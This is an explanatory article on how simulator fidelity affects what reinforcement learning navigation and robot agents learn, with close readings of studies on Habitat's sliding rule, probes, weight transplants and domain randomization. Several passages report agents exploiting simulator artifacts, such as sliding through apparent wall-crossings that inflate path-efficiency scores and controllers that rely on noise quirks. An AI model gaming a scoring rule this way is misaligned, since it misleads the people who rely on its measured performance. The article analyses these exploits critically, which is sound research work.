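# How simulator fidelity shapes what reinforcement learning agents learn and retain

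## Simulators, fidelity and what an agent can retain

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation and takes an action, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward scores the outcome. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. This takes a great many attempts. On a physical robot, each attempt requires time and supervision, and some attempts break things, so engineers usually let the agent practice in a simulator, a program that computes what the robot would sense and how it would move. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes modern simulators that run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time.

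All simulators simplify reality. Some show plain walls under flat light, many treat flexible parts as rigid, and most make people more predictable than they are. Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches reality in one stated respect. An agent trained under a simplification retains its effects when it moves to a better simulator or a real robot, and those effects can be in different parts of the agent.

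### An agent in three parts

A navigation agent that Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) trained for *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* is simple enough to serve as an example throughout. The agent gets a photograph from somewhere inside a building and has to walk to the spot where the camera stood. At each step $t$ it receives a color image $o_t$ of 112 by 112 pixels and picks one of four actions: move forward 25 centimeters, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within a meter of the goal inside 1,000 steps. Lightly simplified, the whole agent is three equations, with $g$ for the goal photograph:

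$$x_t = \phi(o_t, g)$$

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t, a_{t-1})$$

$$a_t \sim \pi(h_t)$$

The encoder $\phi$ turns the two images into a list of numbers, the feature vector $x_t$, which is the only image information the memory receives. The recurrent network $f$ combines $x_t$ with the previous action $a_{t-1}$ and the old memory state to produce a new memory state $h_t$, 128 numbers long. The policy $\pi$ is a single linear layer that converts the memory state, its only input, into a probability for each action.

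Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside all three parts, using reward as the only signal. At each step the reward is 10 if the agent has just succeeded, minus any increase in its distance to the goal, minus 0.01 to discourage delay. Over 500 million steps, the learning algorithm makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected, and it passes the same correction back through the memory to the encoder. This strengthens features that help the agent collect reward, while nothing in the signal favors other features.

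Aljalbout and colleagues describe the simulator's role in the standard formalism, a partially observable Markov decision process. The simulator supplies a transition rule (what state follows from this state and this action), an observation model (what the sensors report in a given state) and the reward. It also sets where episodes start and when they end. In the navigation example, even the reward depends on privileged knowledge, because it uses the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal, which a robot in an unfamiliar house cannot measure.

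### Kinds of fidelity

A simulator can be accurate in one of these respects and crude in another, so calling it "realistic" means little without specifying the respect. The shortcuts below all come from Aljalbout and colleagues' catalogue, regrouped by what the agent would notice.

| Kind of fidelity | What the simulator has to reproduce | Common shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Surfaces, light, the clutter of real rooms | Generic materials, low-detail models, clean layouts |
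| Motion | How the body responds to a command | Rigid links, motors that deliver torque instantly, no battery sag |
| Contact | Sticking, slipping and deforming when things touch | Contact at single points, simplified friction |
| Sensing | The errors of real cameras, depth sensors and gyroscopes | An ideal pinhole camera, random noise of fixed size |
| Task | Rewards, starting situations, safety stops, other people | Rewards from hidden data, resets no one could perform, people on preset paths |

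The errors in some rows are harder to fix than those in others. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robot arms and hands, separates geometric errors, such as wrong joint limits or poor calibration, from errors in friction, contact, delay and deformation. Careful modeling can often reduce the geometric errors, but current physics engines capture the other effects only in part. The survey warns that simplified contact can produce motion that looks plausible on screen but is physically wrong.

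Aljalbout and colleagues also insist on a distinction that the everyday phrase "sim-to-real gap" blurs. The reality gap is a difference between two environments. For motion and contact they write it as

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\,|\,s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\,|\,s,a)\big)\big]$$

The reality gap is the average dissimilarity $D$ between what the simulator predicts next ($T_{\text{sim}}$) and what really follows ($T_{\text{real}}$), taken over the states and actions that occur in reality. A matching formula compares the observations. The performance gap, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, is a property of one particular policy, where $J$ is the total reward the policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Even a tiny reality gap can ruin a policy that depends on the part the simulator gets wrong, while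 a large one does no harm to a policy that never depends on that part. The performance gap is zero for a policy that fails equally badly in simulation and in reality.

The phrase "reality gap" goes back at least to a 1995 conference paper, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), *Noise and the reality gap*. The paper used artificial evolution, which breeds and selects small neural networks, so its evidence comes from a method related to reinforcement learning. Jakobi and colleagues built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot under six centimeters across, from measurements of the real device. They evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and for seeking light under three conditions, with no simulated noise, noise as large as on the real robot, or double that. Then they loaded the controllers onto the robot and scored, out of ten, how closely its behavior matched the simulation. For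 obstacle avoidance, the average scores were 6.2 without noise, 8 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For light seeking, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. Each average rests on only five evolutionary runs and the experimenters' own subjective scoring, so the ordering of the conditions is more reliable than the exact scores.

### How a simulator shapes a representation

Here, a representation is the pattern of activations inside the network that carries information about the agent's input or history. A simplified simulator can shape it by leaving out features of the real environment, by introducing regularities that the real environment lacks, or by determining which situations the agent encounters.

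Omission is the simplest case. If a distinction never matters in the simulator, nothing trains the agent to encode it. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. An agent trained there keeps driving next to an ambulance when it should pull over. The paper formalizes this as a many-to-one mapping, in which several real states collapse into one simulated state. The simulated state is a blind spot if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that map to it. More training in the simulator cannot help, because the situations with and without an ambulance require different actions but look identical to the agent. This analysis assumes that the agent's inputs lack the relevant feature. With a camera-based agent, the ambulance does appear in the pixels,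 but nothing in training taught the encoder to respond to it.

A toy case makes the mechanism exact. Suppose the agent must walk to a ball in a room that also holds three boxes, and in the simulator the ball is always red and the boxes never are. Write $c$ for an object's color and $s$ for its shape. Then

$$P(\text{target} \mid c = \text{red}, s) = P(\text{target} \mid c = \text{red}) = 1$$

In simulation, color alone identifies the ball, so the agent earns full reward with the rule "walk to the red thing", and the reward doesn't push the encoder to represent shape. In a room where every object's color is random, color no longer indicates which object is the ball, and an agent following the same rule finds it one time in four, the same rate as random guessing.

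The red ball is also a false regularity, a pattern that holds in the simulator and not outside it. Jakobi and colleagues found a real example. One of their noise-free controllers circled the arena by always turning exactly ninety degrees, which worked because a noise-free simulated robot responds identically every time. The physical robot never turned the same angle twice, so it could not settle into the circuit, and it hit objects on the side where its controller was blind. A light-seeking controller from the double-noise condition depended on the excess noise. It needed random jolts to push both of its light sensors over a threshold at once. On the real robot, with fewer jolts, it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp.

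Reinforcement learning readily finds such patterns because it favors any behavior that raises the reward. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) reports that navigation agents have taken paths that appear to pass through walls by sliding along obstacles after a collision. When *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested one recent agent without sliding, its success rate fell from 67.5% to 31.4%.

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposed a method for dealing with this problem. It divided a simulator into features that correspond to something real and "implementation aspects", arbitrary details that exist only because the program needed some value there. If the designer varies those details at random from trial to trial, a controller that relies on them will sometimes fail, and only controllers that rely on the real features will score well every time.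 Jakobi claimed that the simulation's inaccuracy would then not matter. He supported this with two robots, one that performed a simple memory task and one that steered toward a triangle and away from a square. But the claim holds only if the real features are enough for the task and the designer has found all the arbitrary ones, which Jakobi called the hardest part.

The modern name for this is domain randomization. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), reviewing it in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write the training goal as

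$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the agent's weights and $\xi$ for the simulator's settings, such as masses, friction, delays, colors and camera position. Ordinary training maximizes the reward for one fixed $\xi$. Domain randomization draws a new $\xi$ from a chosen range, usually at the start of each episode, and maximizes the average reward, in the hope that reality falls within or near that range. Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2020), in the survey *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, distinguish visual randomization from dynamics randomization, which varies the physics. In the toy room, random colors make the color rule useless during training, so the agent can only get the reward by relying on shape. When the physics is randomized, an agent with memory can also learn to infer from recent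 motion what kind of body it is controlling.

Muratore and colleagues warn that randomizing with too little noise is pointless and that too much makes learning fail. Randomization also cannot vary what the designer left out of the simulator. For example, randomizing colors does not add an ambulance to the road.

Coverage is the least visible of these effects. In most machine learning the training data is fixed in advance, but a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data by acting. A change in how the simulated body moves therefore changes which images the encoder trains on, even if the renderer draws them all perfectly. Starting positions also matter. If the ball in the toy room is always in view at the start, the agent can walk straight to it, and training barely exercises its memory of which rooms it has already searched. Simulated resets can also place objects with a precision and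 speed that no one could reproduce. Aljalbout and colleagues note that this gives the agent a mix of situations unlike any it will meet in use.

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studied the extreme case of agents with no vision, which sensed only their own movement and had to reach a point given by its coordinates. Agents trained across many scanned houses reached the goal in 95.1% of test episodes in new buildings, mostly by following walls. An agent trained in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same across episodes, never learned to follow walls. It memorized the shortest paths and succeeded in 100% of episodes in that house but in none elsewhere. Because the agent was trained with both a single house and fixed coordinates, it is unclear which contributed more to its failure elsewhere.

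### Three senses of "retained"

When an agent moves to a new environment, retaining what it learned can mean three things. The first is zero-shot transfer, in which the agent works in the new environment without further training. Measuring this takes only a test run. The second is that the agent's representation persists through fine-tuning in the new environment. The third is that the old weights let the agent learn the new task faster than it would from random weights.

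Zero-shot transfer is the agent's success rate in the new environment before any training there. A head start is how many fewer training steps the agent needs than a newly initialized agent to reach the same success rate, so a claim about it needs that second agent as a comparison. Success rates in the new environment don't show persistence, because two agents can reach the same rate, one by building on its old features and the other by overwriting them. Telling them apart requires looking inside the network or testing the old ability again.

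A controller that transfers poorly may still give later training a head start. Jakobi and colleagues describe an experiment by Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi in which Khepera controllers transferred poorly from simulation but became successful after a few more generations of evolution on the real robot. For a rough comparison, Jakobi's later paper reports that other researchers had needed 100 generations, or 65 hours, to evolve collision-free navigation on a Khepera entirely in the real world. The setups differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best. What an agent retains can also be unwelcome. If most of the balls in the fine-tuning data happen to be red, the color rule will survive fine-tuning and keep failing on balls of other colors.

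### Looking inside the agent

Researchers have a few tools for finding out which part of an agent holds which information. Wijmans and colleagues used several of them on their blind agents. All their reported results come from a simulator, so they show how the tools work but provide no evidence about transfer to robots.

A probe is a small network trained to read some quantity from another network's activations while that network's weights stay frozen. Although the blind agents had no collision sensor, a linear probe on their memory state could detect with 98% accuracy whether the last action had ended in a collision, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten of the 3,072 memory values were enough for 96%. Probes need a control because a probe may succeed by learning the task itself or by using structure that any network would have. Wijmans and colleagues therefore also tried to decode floor plans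 from the memory of an untrained agent moved along the same route. The overlap with the true floor plan averaged 12.5%, compared with 32.5% for the trained agent.

A failed probe is harder to interpret. The same researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents that had a depth camera. Those agents may not build maps, or may store them in a form that the decoder missed. Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that sight gives agents easier ways to solve the task, so they never need to learn a map during training. If they are right, agents with a richer simulated sensor can end up remembering less about their surroundings.

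Ablation removes or disables something and measures how much performance drops. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the agent's memory to the most recent step, success dropped to nearly zero. Performance improved as they lengthened the memory, up to about a thousand steps. This shows that the agent depends on its long history, which no probe could have shown. However, an ablated network may also fail because the change puts it in a state it never encountered in training. Training agents under the restriction from the start is a fairer test. Agents trained with a memory of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could train that way, still performed worse than the unrestricted agent.

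Wijmans and colleagues transplanted memory from one agent to another. After the first agent had reached its goal, they gave its final memory state to a second agent at the same starting point, and the second agent took shortcuts. Its path efficiency, a score that reaches 100% when every episode ends in success by the shortest route, was 85.0%, against 62.9% for the first. It also beat control agents that received an empty memory or one from an untrained network. However, the second agent had trained with such memories, so the experiment shows that the first agent's memory contained information useful for navigation, but not how much of it the first agent used.

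A weight transplant transfers what an agent learned in training, rather than its record of one walk. The experimenter loads part of a trained agent, such as the encoder's weights, into a new agent, trains the remaining parts, and compares the result with an agent trained from scratch. Monaci and colleagues transfer weights between two versions of a simulator and report that some abilities are retained if the encoder's weights are included. Retaining an ability suggests that the transplanted part carries it. A failed transplant is harder to interpret, because the ability may have depended on a match between the encoder and the old memory that the transplant broke. The experimenter also has to consider whether the transplanted weights were frozen, since weights that continue training may help only as a good starting point.

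Researchers can also test whether a network represents simulated and real inputs differently by training a classifier to tell which source its activations came from. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about the source, though this may be harmless if the policy doesn't use it. Accuracy near 50% isn't necessarily good, because an encoder that outputs the same numbers for every image would also produce it.

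With all these methods, a probe may read information that the policy doesn't use. In the navigation agent of Monaci and colleagues, for example, the policy is a linear map from 128 memory values to four action scores, so the memory state can change in at least 124 independent directions without altering the current action. A probe can read those directions as easily as any others. Information stored there may still affect later actions, since each memory state feeds into the next, or it may never affect any.

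In the toy room, a probe might well recover shape from the encoder of an agent that learned only to chase red, because many image filters preserve a ball's outline whether or not the task requires it. To find out whether the policy uses shape, the experimenter has to change the object's shape, keep its color, and see whether the agent walks somewhere else.

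## How a simplified collision rule changes what a navigation agent learns to see

Monaci and colleagues trained their navigation agent in Habitat, a simulator that renders scanned buildings. When Habitat's "sliding" setting is on, an agent that walks into a wall glides along it instead of stopping. According to AI Habitat's navigation contest announcement, *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), game engines use sliding because it gives human players smooth control, and four other simulators (MINOS, DeepMind Lab, AI2-THOR and the first version of Gibson) used it by default. A real robot's bump sensors force it to stop on contact.

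Monaci and colleagues report that turning sliding on or off affects how an agent steers and also how well its encoder learns to compare images. This happens even though sliding simplifies only motion, and the renderer draws the same picture from any given spot under either setting. Their evidence comes from reinforcement learning agents that they moved between two settings of one simulator. An earlier study tested the switch on a real robot.

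### How sliding distorts simulated scores

That earlier study is *Sim2Real Predictivity*, by Kadian, Truong and colleagues, who noticed the apparent walks through walls. The exploit depends on how Habitat measures path efficiency, for which the standard formula is

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest walkable path, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. When an agent slides along an obstacle, Habitat adds to $p_i$ the length of the straight line between the start and end of the slide, even if that line cuts through the obstacle. Habitat therefore undercounts the distance when the agent slides around a corner.

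To test whether this matters on a robot, Kadian and colleagues trained nine agents to reach a point given by its coordinates. The agents differed in their sensors (color camera, depth camera, or depth estimated from color) and in the simulator settings they trained under. The researchers then scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles and ran the same episodes in the scanned copy and on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot in the real room, for 810 runs in all. They measured a simulator's quality by the ordinary correlation, across the nine agents, between the score in simulation and the score on the robot. A value near 1 means that agents that score higher in simulation also tend to score higher on the robot.

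Under the rules of the 2019 Habitat contest, which had sliding on, the correlation between simulation and robot results was 0.603 for path efficiency and 0.18 for success. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. With sliding off, the correlations rose to 0.875 for path efficiency and 0.844 for success, and simulation ranked five of the 36 agent pairs in the wrong order by path efficiency, down from nine. The whole improvement comes from turning sliding off, because no other setting changed.

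The size of the improvement is less certain. Kadian and colleagues searched over sliding and 11 levels of motion noise, and kept the combination with the highest correlation on the same nine agents in the same room, so the figures are probably somewhat inflated. That combination had no motion noise, although real robots move imprecisely. The researchers suspect that their noise model didn't match the robot. Adding a realistic-sounding detail can evidently make a simulator a worse guide to real performance. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) later applied the same measure to robot manipulation, using policies trained on real demonstrations. The correlation was −0.475 for a generic simulated benchmark and 0.895 for simulations that copied the real setup.

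Turning sliding off makes the test harder for every agent. When Kadian and colleagues turned it off in new simulated buildings, the three agents trained with sliding lost 42% to 47% of their path efficiency, and the six trained without it lost 13% to 38%. A lower score without sliding could mean that the agent learned less, or only that walls now block its path. Monaci and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations.

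### Four ways to compare two photographs

They started from a conflict between published results. An agent that has to find the spot where a photograph was taken must compare the photograph with its current view to work out where the goal is, a problem called relative pose estimation in computer vision. *FGPrompt* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported 90.4% success with a small encoder that learned from reward alone. *End-to-End (Instance)-Image Goal Navigation through Correspondence as an Emergent Phenomenon* (Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues, 2024) reported 94.0% with DEBiT, a much larger encoder, but only after pre-training it to compare images. The paper found reward too weak a signal to train DEBiT from scratch. If the small encoder really did as well without pre-training, then rewarding an agent for reaching the goal would be enough to teach a network to compare images, and vision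 researchers would not need labeled training data for this problem.

Monaci and colleagues checked the public code of six navigation projects. Five, including DEBiT, turned sliding off. The sixth, FGPrompt, left it on, the default setting, and the researchers ran its code to make sure.

They then retrained the competing designs under identical conditions, each for 500 million steps in 72 scanned buildings, and tested them in 14 others. The designs differ in when they combine the goal photograph with the agent's current view. In late fusion, separate networks reduce each image to a summary before the two are compared, which loses much of the local detail. Channel stacking joins the three color channels of each image into one six-channel image and feeds it to a single network. Every filter then processes both images at once, but only at the same location, so matching a chair on the left of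 one image to the same chair on the right of the other takes several layers.

SpaceToDepth, an optional block that Sun and colleagues used together with stacking, folds neighboring pixels into extra channels. It divides the width and height by four and multiplies the number of channels by 16, so a single filter covers a larger area. DEBiT cuts both images into patches and uses cross-attention, so every patch of one image can draw information directly from any patch of the other.

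The table gives success rates for agents that trained and took the test under the same collision rule.

| Encoder | With sliding | Without sliding |
|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, small convolutional network | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Channel stacking, same network | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| Channel stacking, same network with SpaceToDepth | 83.6% | 31.7% |
| Channel stacking, small transformer | 71.1% | 35.3% |
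| DEBiT, trained from scratch | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DEBiT, pre-trained | 90.5% | 81.7% |

The stacking agents lost about half their success or more when sliding was off, while pre-trained DEBiT lost nine points. One summary line in the paper mistakenly describes the realistic setting as the one with sliding on, but the tables and surrounding text show that it is the one with sliding off. The 83.6% is a little below what Sun and colleagues reported for the same encoder, but they used larger images, coarser turns and a shorter time limit.

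SpaceToDepth made no difference when sliding was on, but when sliding was off, the agent with SpaceToDepth did 13 points worse than the agent without it. Monaci and colleagues used the SpaceToDepth version for all their transplants of the stacking agent, so they were studying the design with the largest drop.

### Moving weights from one rule to the other

The stacking agent trained with sliding succeeded in 54.6% of episodes when tested without sliding, compared with 31.7% for the agent trained without sliding. Both had trained for 500 million steps. Training in the less realistic simulator, which allowed sliding, produced the better agent for the more realistic one, so the difficulty of the test can't fully explain the other agent's lower success rate. After another 100 million steps of fine-tuning without sliding, the agent first trained with sliding reached 65.7%.

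They then loaded only parts of the sliding-trained agent into a new agent and trained the new parts without sliding. Below, "action part" means the memory, the policy and a small component that encodes the previous action. All results are from tests without sliding.

| Encoder | Action part | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without sliding | Trained without sliding | 31.7% |
| From the sliding agent, frozen | From the sliding agent, frozen | 54.6% |
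| From the sliding agent, fine-tuned | From the sliding agent, fine-tuned | 65.7% |
| New | From the sliding agent, frozen | 0.0% |
| New | From the sliding agent, fine-tuned | 6.1% |
| From the sliding agent, frozen | New | 26.4% |
| From the sliding agent, fine-tuned | New | 38.5% |

Loading the action part without its encoder was worse than loading nothing. The memory and policy had still learned something useful, but they were matched to the old encoder. The agent with both parts reached 65.7%, compared with 38.5% for the agent with the encoder alone.

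Monaci and colleagues conclude that sliding improved the encoder, because an agent that received the transplanted encoder and trained it further without sliding reached 38.5%, while an agent trained entirely without sliding reached 31.7%. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agent reached only 26.4% when the transplanted encoder was frozen, which is below the agent with no transplant. The encoder therefore helped only as a starting point for more training. One possible reason is that the new memory and policy had to learn without sliding, which was as hard for them as for any untrained network. The gain of seven points is also smaller than the effect of a change in architecture, since the stacking agent without SpaceToDepth reached 44.6% without sliding.

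The fine-tuned agent trained for a total of 600 million steps and the comparison agent for 500 million. A fair control would have trained the comparison agent for another 100 million steps, but the paper doesn't include one. The extra training probably wouldn't have closed the 34-point gap, because Monaci and colleagues say that every design converged within 500 million steps, and the 54.6% result needed no extra steps. They do not state how long they trained the agents with only one transplanted part.

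They also report only one success rate per agent, without error bars, and don't mention repeating runs with different random seeds. The test had 994 episodes, so the choice of episodes alone gives each success rate a standard error of about 1.5 points and is unlikely to explain a seven-point gap. Variation between training runs is harder to judge. Sun and colleagues averaged three runs and found a variance below 0.0001, or a standard deviation under one point, but their agents trained with sliding and learned well. Agents that barely learn the task could easily vary more. The gaps of 23 and 34 points look large enough to trust, but the seven-point gap credited to the encoder needs to be checked with repeated training runs.

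### Reading the goal's position from the encoder

To test the encoders more directly, Monaci and colleagues froze each agent's encoder and trained a probe, a network of about three million weights, on top of it. The probe estimated the goal camera's position and rotation relative to the agent, along with visibility, the share of the goal photograph that appears in the current view. Habitat supplied the correct answers for about 68 million image pairs. The researchers scored position and rotation only for pairs with enough overlap to make the question answerable, and counted an answer as correct if it was within two meters and 20 degrees.

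For the SpaceToDepth agent trained with sliding, 41.6% of answers were correct, compared with 31.9% for the one trained without it. On a stricter test, within one meter and ten degrees, the scores were 18.4% and 12.5%.

The paper includes no untrained encoder as a control, but the encoder from one of the failed transplants comes close. It was trained with the action part frozen, in an agent with 0% success, and the probe still scored 22.9% on it. The encoder trained with sliding exceeds that score by about twice as much as the encoder trained without sliding.

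The encoder also retained its pose information. After the agent trained with sliding was fine-tuned for 100 million steps without it, with every weight free to change, the probe score was 41.4%, almost unchanged. Training only in that more realistic setting had produced an encoder with less pose information.

Monaci and colleagues report a clear correlation between probe scores and navigation performance, but it is loose in several of their comparisons. For example, the agent with only a transplanted encoder had a probe score of 41.6% after fine-tuning and succeeded in 38.5% of episodes, while the fully transplanted agent had a probe score of 41.4% and succeeded in 65.7%. How well the probe can read an agent's pose cannot account for that difference in success, which most likely comes from the memory and policy.

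The stacking agent without SpaceToDepth had a success rate of 83.2% with sliding and 44.6% without, but its probe score only fell from 29.3% to 26.9%. Late-fusion agents, which hardly ever find the goal, score between 26% and 30% on the same probe. An agent can seemingly find the goal four times out of five with an encoder that reveals very little about pose. The low probe score may be partly an artifact, since the probe for this version compresses the features at each image location to 16 numbers, compared with 192 for the version with SpaceToDepth, to keep the probes equal in size. Or the agent may rely on cruder information, such as whether the goal is roughly ahead, and correct its course as it moves.

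### An agent that had already learned to compare images

If sliding helps because it trains the encoder better, it should do little for an agent whose encoder is already good. DEBiT is a suitable test case because Bono and colleagues trained its encoder in two stages before any navigation. In the first stage, cross-view completion, the network gets two views of the same scene, one with patches missing, and fills in the missing patches from the other view. To do this, it must work out which parts of the two images correspond. This stage used 1.8 million image pairs from Habitat. The second stage trained the network on relative pose and visibility, the same quantities as in the probe, so DEBiT's probe score of 96.8% is unsurprising.

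After pre-training, Bono and colleagues froze the encoder. They then used reward to train the memory, the policy and a second, smaller encoder, which takes only the current view as input and handles things like free space and obstacles.

Both pre-training stages improved navigation. With 100 million steps of navigation training, the version of DEBiT that Monaci and colleagues later used reached 6.8% success without pre-training, 23.6% with the pose stage alone, 65.7% with completion alone and 81.2% with both. The agent pre-trained only on pose had an encoder that got 66.4% of poses right, far more than any stacking agent's, but still navigated badly. This is another reason not to treat pose accuracy as a proxy for what a policy needs.

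Monaci and colleagues repeated the switch between collision rules with DEBiT. The agent trained with sliding succeeded in 90.5% of episodes when sliding was allowed and 59.5% when it was not. Fine-tuning raised its success rate without sliding to 79.6%, compared with 81.7% for the agent trained without sliding from the start.

Suddenly removing sliding lowered both agents' performance by similar amounts, 31 points for DEBiT and 29 for the stacking agent. But DEBiT learns the task well when trained without sliding, so a period of practice with sliding doesn't improve it. The same practice greatly improves the stacking agent, which learns the task badly without it.

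The two-point difference between 79.6% and 81.7% means little, because changing only DEBiT's memory size raised its result from 81.7% to 83.7%. The gap in path efficiency is larger, with 46.9% for the fine-tuned agent and 52.0% for the agent that never slid. The fine-tuned agent may have kept some habits it learned when it could slide, though nobody tested this.

### Is the encoder undertrained?

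Monaci and colleagues suggest a single explanation for these results. An agent in training constantly bumps into things. Without sliding, it gets stuck, which they confirmed by watching it, and it seldom covers the last few meters to the goal. The encoder therefore receives few image pairs in which the current view shows the same place as the goal photograph, the pairs from which it could learn to compare images. With sliding, the agent moves along the walls and reaches the goal more often, so the encoder receives more of these pairs.

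This is a coverage effect, because the collision rule changes which images the agent collects. Calling the agents "undertrained" is slightly misleading, since they had plenty of training steps but not enough of the right experience.

The agents' failures fit this account. In tests without sliding, the stacking agent trained without sliding mostly stopped too early, more than a meter from the goal, as expected of an agent that cannot tell whether it has arrived. The one trained with sliding mostly ran out of time, usually stuck far from the goal. DEBiT trained with sliding failed in much the same way.

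However, the reward could also cause early stopping. Each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode can last 1,000 steps, so an agent that wanders until time runs out loses up to 10 points before any discounting of later rewards, as much as the bonus for success. An agent that is unlikely to reach the goal can score higher by stopping at once, however well it can recognize the goal. It would then see the goal even less often, so each cause would strengthen the other.

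DEBiT also fits the undertraining account, with some reservations. It differs from the stacking agent in size, architecture and its second encoder as well as in pre-training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of pre-training. When Monaci and colleagues trained DEBiT from scratch, it scored 0% even with sliding on. Easier collisions were not enough to train an encoder that large, and the weak reward signal was a separate problem.

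A recent drone experiment had a similar result. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) compares agents with and without a pre-trained encoder and policy in the last stage of training, a series of increasingly difficult levels. The pre-trained agent progressed through the levels, while the one that started from scratch never got past the first. Because the researchers pre-trained the encoder and policy together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

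The undertraining explanation has not been tested directly for the navigation agent. Monaci and colleagues do not report how often the goal was in view during training under each rule. They also did not train an agent without sliding that starts some of its episodes close to the goal, which would supply the missing image pairs without changing the collision rule. If undertraining is the cause, that agent's probe score should rise toward 41.6%. For now, undertraining is the best available explanation for the difference between the encoders. It explains less of the difference in success, since the transplanted encoder by itself recovered only seven of the 34 points.

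Monaci and colleagues tested no robots, and Habitat without sliding is still a simulator. The closest available check is Kadian and colleagues' robot tests. According to AI Habitat's contest page, policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but the three agents trained with sliding did reasonably well in the laboratory room, with path efficiencies of 58% to 64%. Among the agents that had only a color camera, the one trained with sliding did best on the robot, at 61% against 44% and 33% for the two trained without it. This result is consistent with undertraining in agents that have to learn everything from color images. With a depth camera, the best agent was one trained without sliding, at 74%. But the agents trained without sliding had also trained with motion noise and the others had not, so either difference could be responsible, and the comparison rests on one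 agent per setting in a single room.

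## What randomized visuals do to an agent's visual encoder

Visual domain randomization changes the training images directly, by varying the appearance of walls, floors, lights and sometimes the robot in each episode or even at every step. The sliding rule affected the encoder indirectly, by changing where the agent went.

There is good evidence that randomizing a simulator's visuals helps networks trained in it work with real cameras, but much less is known about what it does inside the network. The most detailed evidence on that comes from two 2019 studies of reinforcement learning agents, neither of which used a real robot.

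### Crude hallways and checkered tables

In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) used reinforcement learning to train a drone to avoid collisions in nine hand-built model hallways. They varied the lights and furniture and covered the walls with random textures such as wood, metal, carpet and stone, so the images looked nothing like photographs. In two university buildings, the drone flew an average of 27.3 and 13.7 meters between collisions, compared with 12.5 and 7.6 meters for a network that had learned only to predict whether the next meter was free. These averages are rough because they come from 30 collisions in total. In another flight, the drone hit a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it, which it had never encountered in training.

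Both controllers had trained on randomized images, so the flights show that transfer is possible but not that randomization caused it. To test the cause, Sadeghi and Levine used a simpler supervised task, marking the free space in 620 real photographs. A network trained on nine hallways with random textures and lighting clearly beat one trained on the same hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also beat a network trained on a realistic scan of a single hallway in one of the buildings where they took the test photographs, though that network's training images also varied less in layout.

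Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, went further and used only unrealistic textures: flat colors, gradients and checker patterns. They used supervised learning to train a detector on labeled images to locate an object on a table. It located objects in real images to within about 1.5 centimeters, and a robot using two of the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The target's color was also random, so the detector had to rely on shape and size, as in the toy room with randomly colored objects.

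The detector's accuracy dropped markedly when it was trained with fewer than 1,000 different textures. With 1,000 textures, a detector trained on 1,000 images did about as well as one trained on 10,000. But random textures alone didn't teach the detector to ignore other objects. When the researchers left other objects out of the training images, the average error with such objects on the table rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters.

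Tobin and colleagues also note that Sadeghi and Levine's network started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs. Given enough simulated images, Tobin and colleagues' detectors did nearly as well starting from random weights as from ImageNet weights. Randomized images alone can therefore train an encoder that works on real ones, at least when the network learns from exact labels. Reward is a weaker signal, as DEBiT's failure to learn from scratch showed.

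### Realistic textures and reconstructed rooms

Current projects tend to randomize within more realistic images. *GeoLoco* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to walk using a color camera, varies the light's brightness and color, the direction of shadows and the ground material. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025), which trains a humanoid to open doors, puts random realistic materials on every surface and uses 5,233 lighting backdrops. A teacher agent first learned the task by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's exact state. A student with only a camera and body sensors then learned to imitate the teacher, and reinforcement learning refined the student.

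The table gives success rates in simulation, on textures that the researchers had held back from training.

| Training visuals | Push door, lever | Pull door, lever | Push door, bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Solid colors, varied lighting | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| 10% texture randomization, varied lighting | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Full texture randomization, fixed lighting | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
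| Full texture randomization, varied lighting | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

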